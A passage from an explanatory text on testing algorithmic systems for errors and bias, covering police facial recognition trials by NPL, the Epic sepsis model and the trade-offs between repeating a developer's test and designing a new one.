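Testing the new software at a setting where it makes mistakes gives better evidence. NPL lowered the threshold until 5% of searches gave a false positive, and found significant differences by age but not by race or sex. Cognitec's software had shown large racial differences at an overall false positive rate of only 2.7%. The replacement therefore seems fairer, and not only because it makes fewer errors.

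Neither test reproduced police conditions. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, whereas police images often come from security cameras, and Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors found officers submitting blurred ones. The live database is also about 105 times the size of the test one, and every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If a search has a false-positive rate $f$ in a database, and false matches arise independently, the rate in a database $k$ times as large with the same mix of people is

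$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With $k$ = 105, a rate of 0.4% becomes about 34%. The real increase is probably smaller, because some faces produce false matches much more often than others. But a threshold that gave no errors among 180,000 photographs could give some among 19 million. The Home Office says in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test that it will use other evidence as well as NPL's to choose the settings, and will monitor the results.

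### Repeating a test or designing a new one

Re-running Epic's test on Epic's data would probably have given an AUC close to Epic's own. The Michigan researchers learned more because they used different patients and counted only the scores that came early enough to help. Similarly, the pymetrics data showed what happened at individual employers, which re-running a hiring vendor's bias test would not have shown.

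But a developer can easily dispute a new test. Epic could say that Michigan had not set the model up properly. With Epic's data, the Michigan team could have first reproduced Epic's figure and then changed one condition at a time to show how much of the fall in performance came from the patients, the definition of sepsis and the timing.

Cost also affects the choice. Repeating a test is cheap if the developer hands over its data and code, because much of the expense lies in collecting and labelling cases. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2023) needed 401 volunteers and 3,914 photographs to test software from NEC. The police paid for that collection once, and NPL then reused it to test software from Cognitec and Idemia. Each reuse lowers the cost per system, though developers may eventually learn to do well on a familiar set.

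Sharing also helps with the shortage of people who can do this work. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls for every police force to test routinely for bias. England and Wales have 43 forces, and few are likely to employ anyone who could design a test like NPL's. A national laboratory could run the controlled comparison once for all of them. Each force could then do a smaller check that needs less expertise, such as recording which of its searches led officers to the wrong person, and that person's ethnicity, sex and age.
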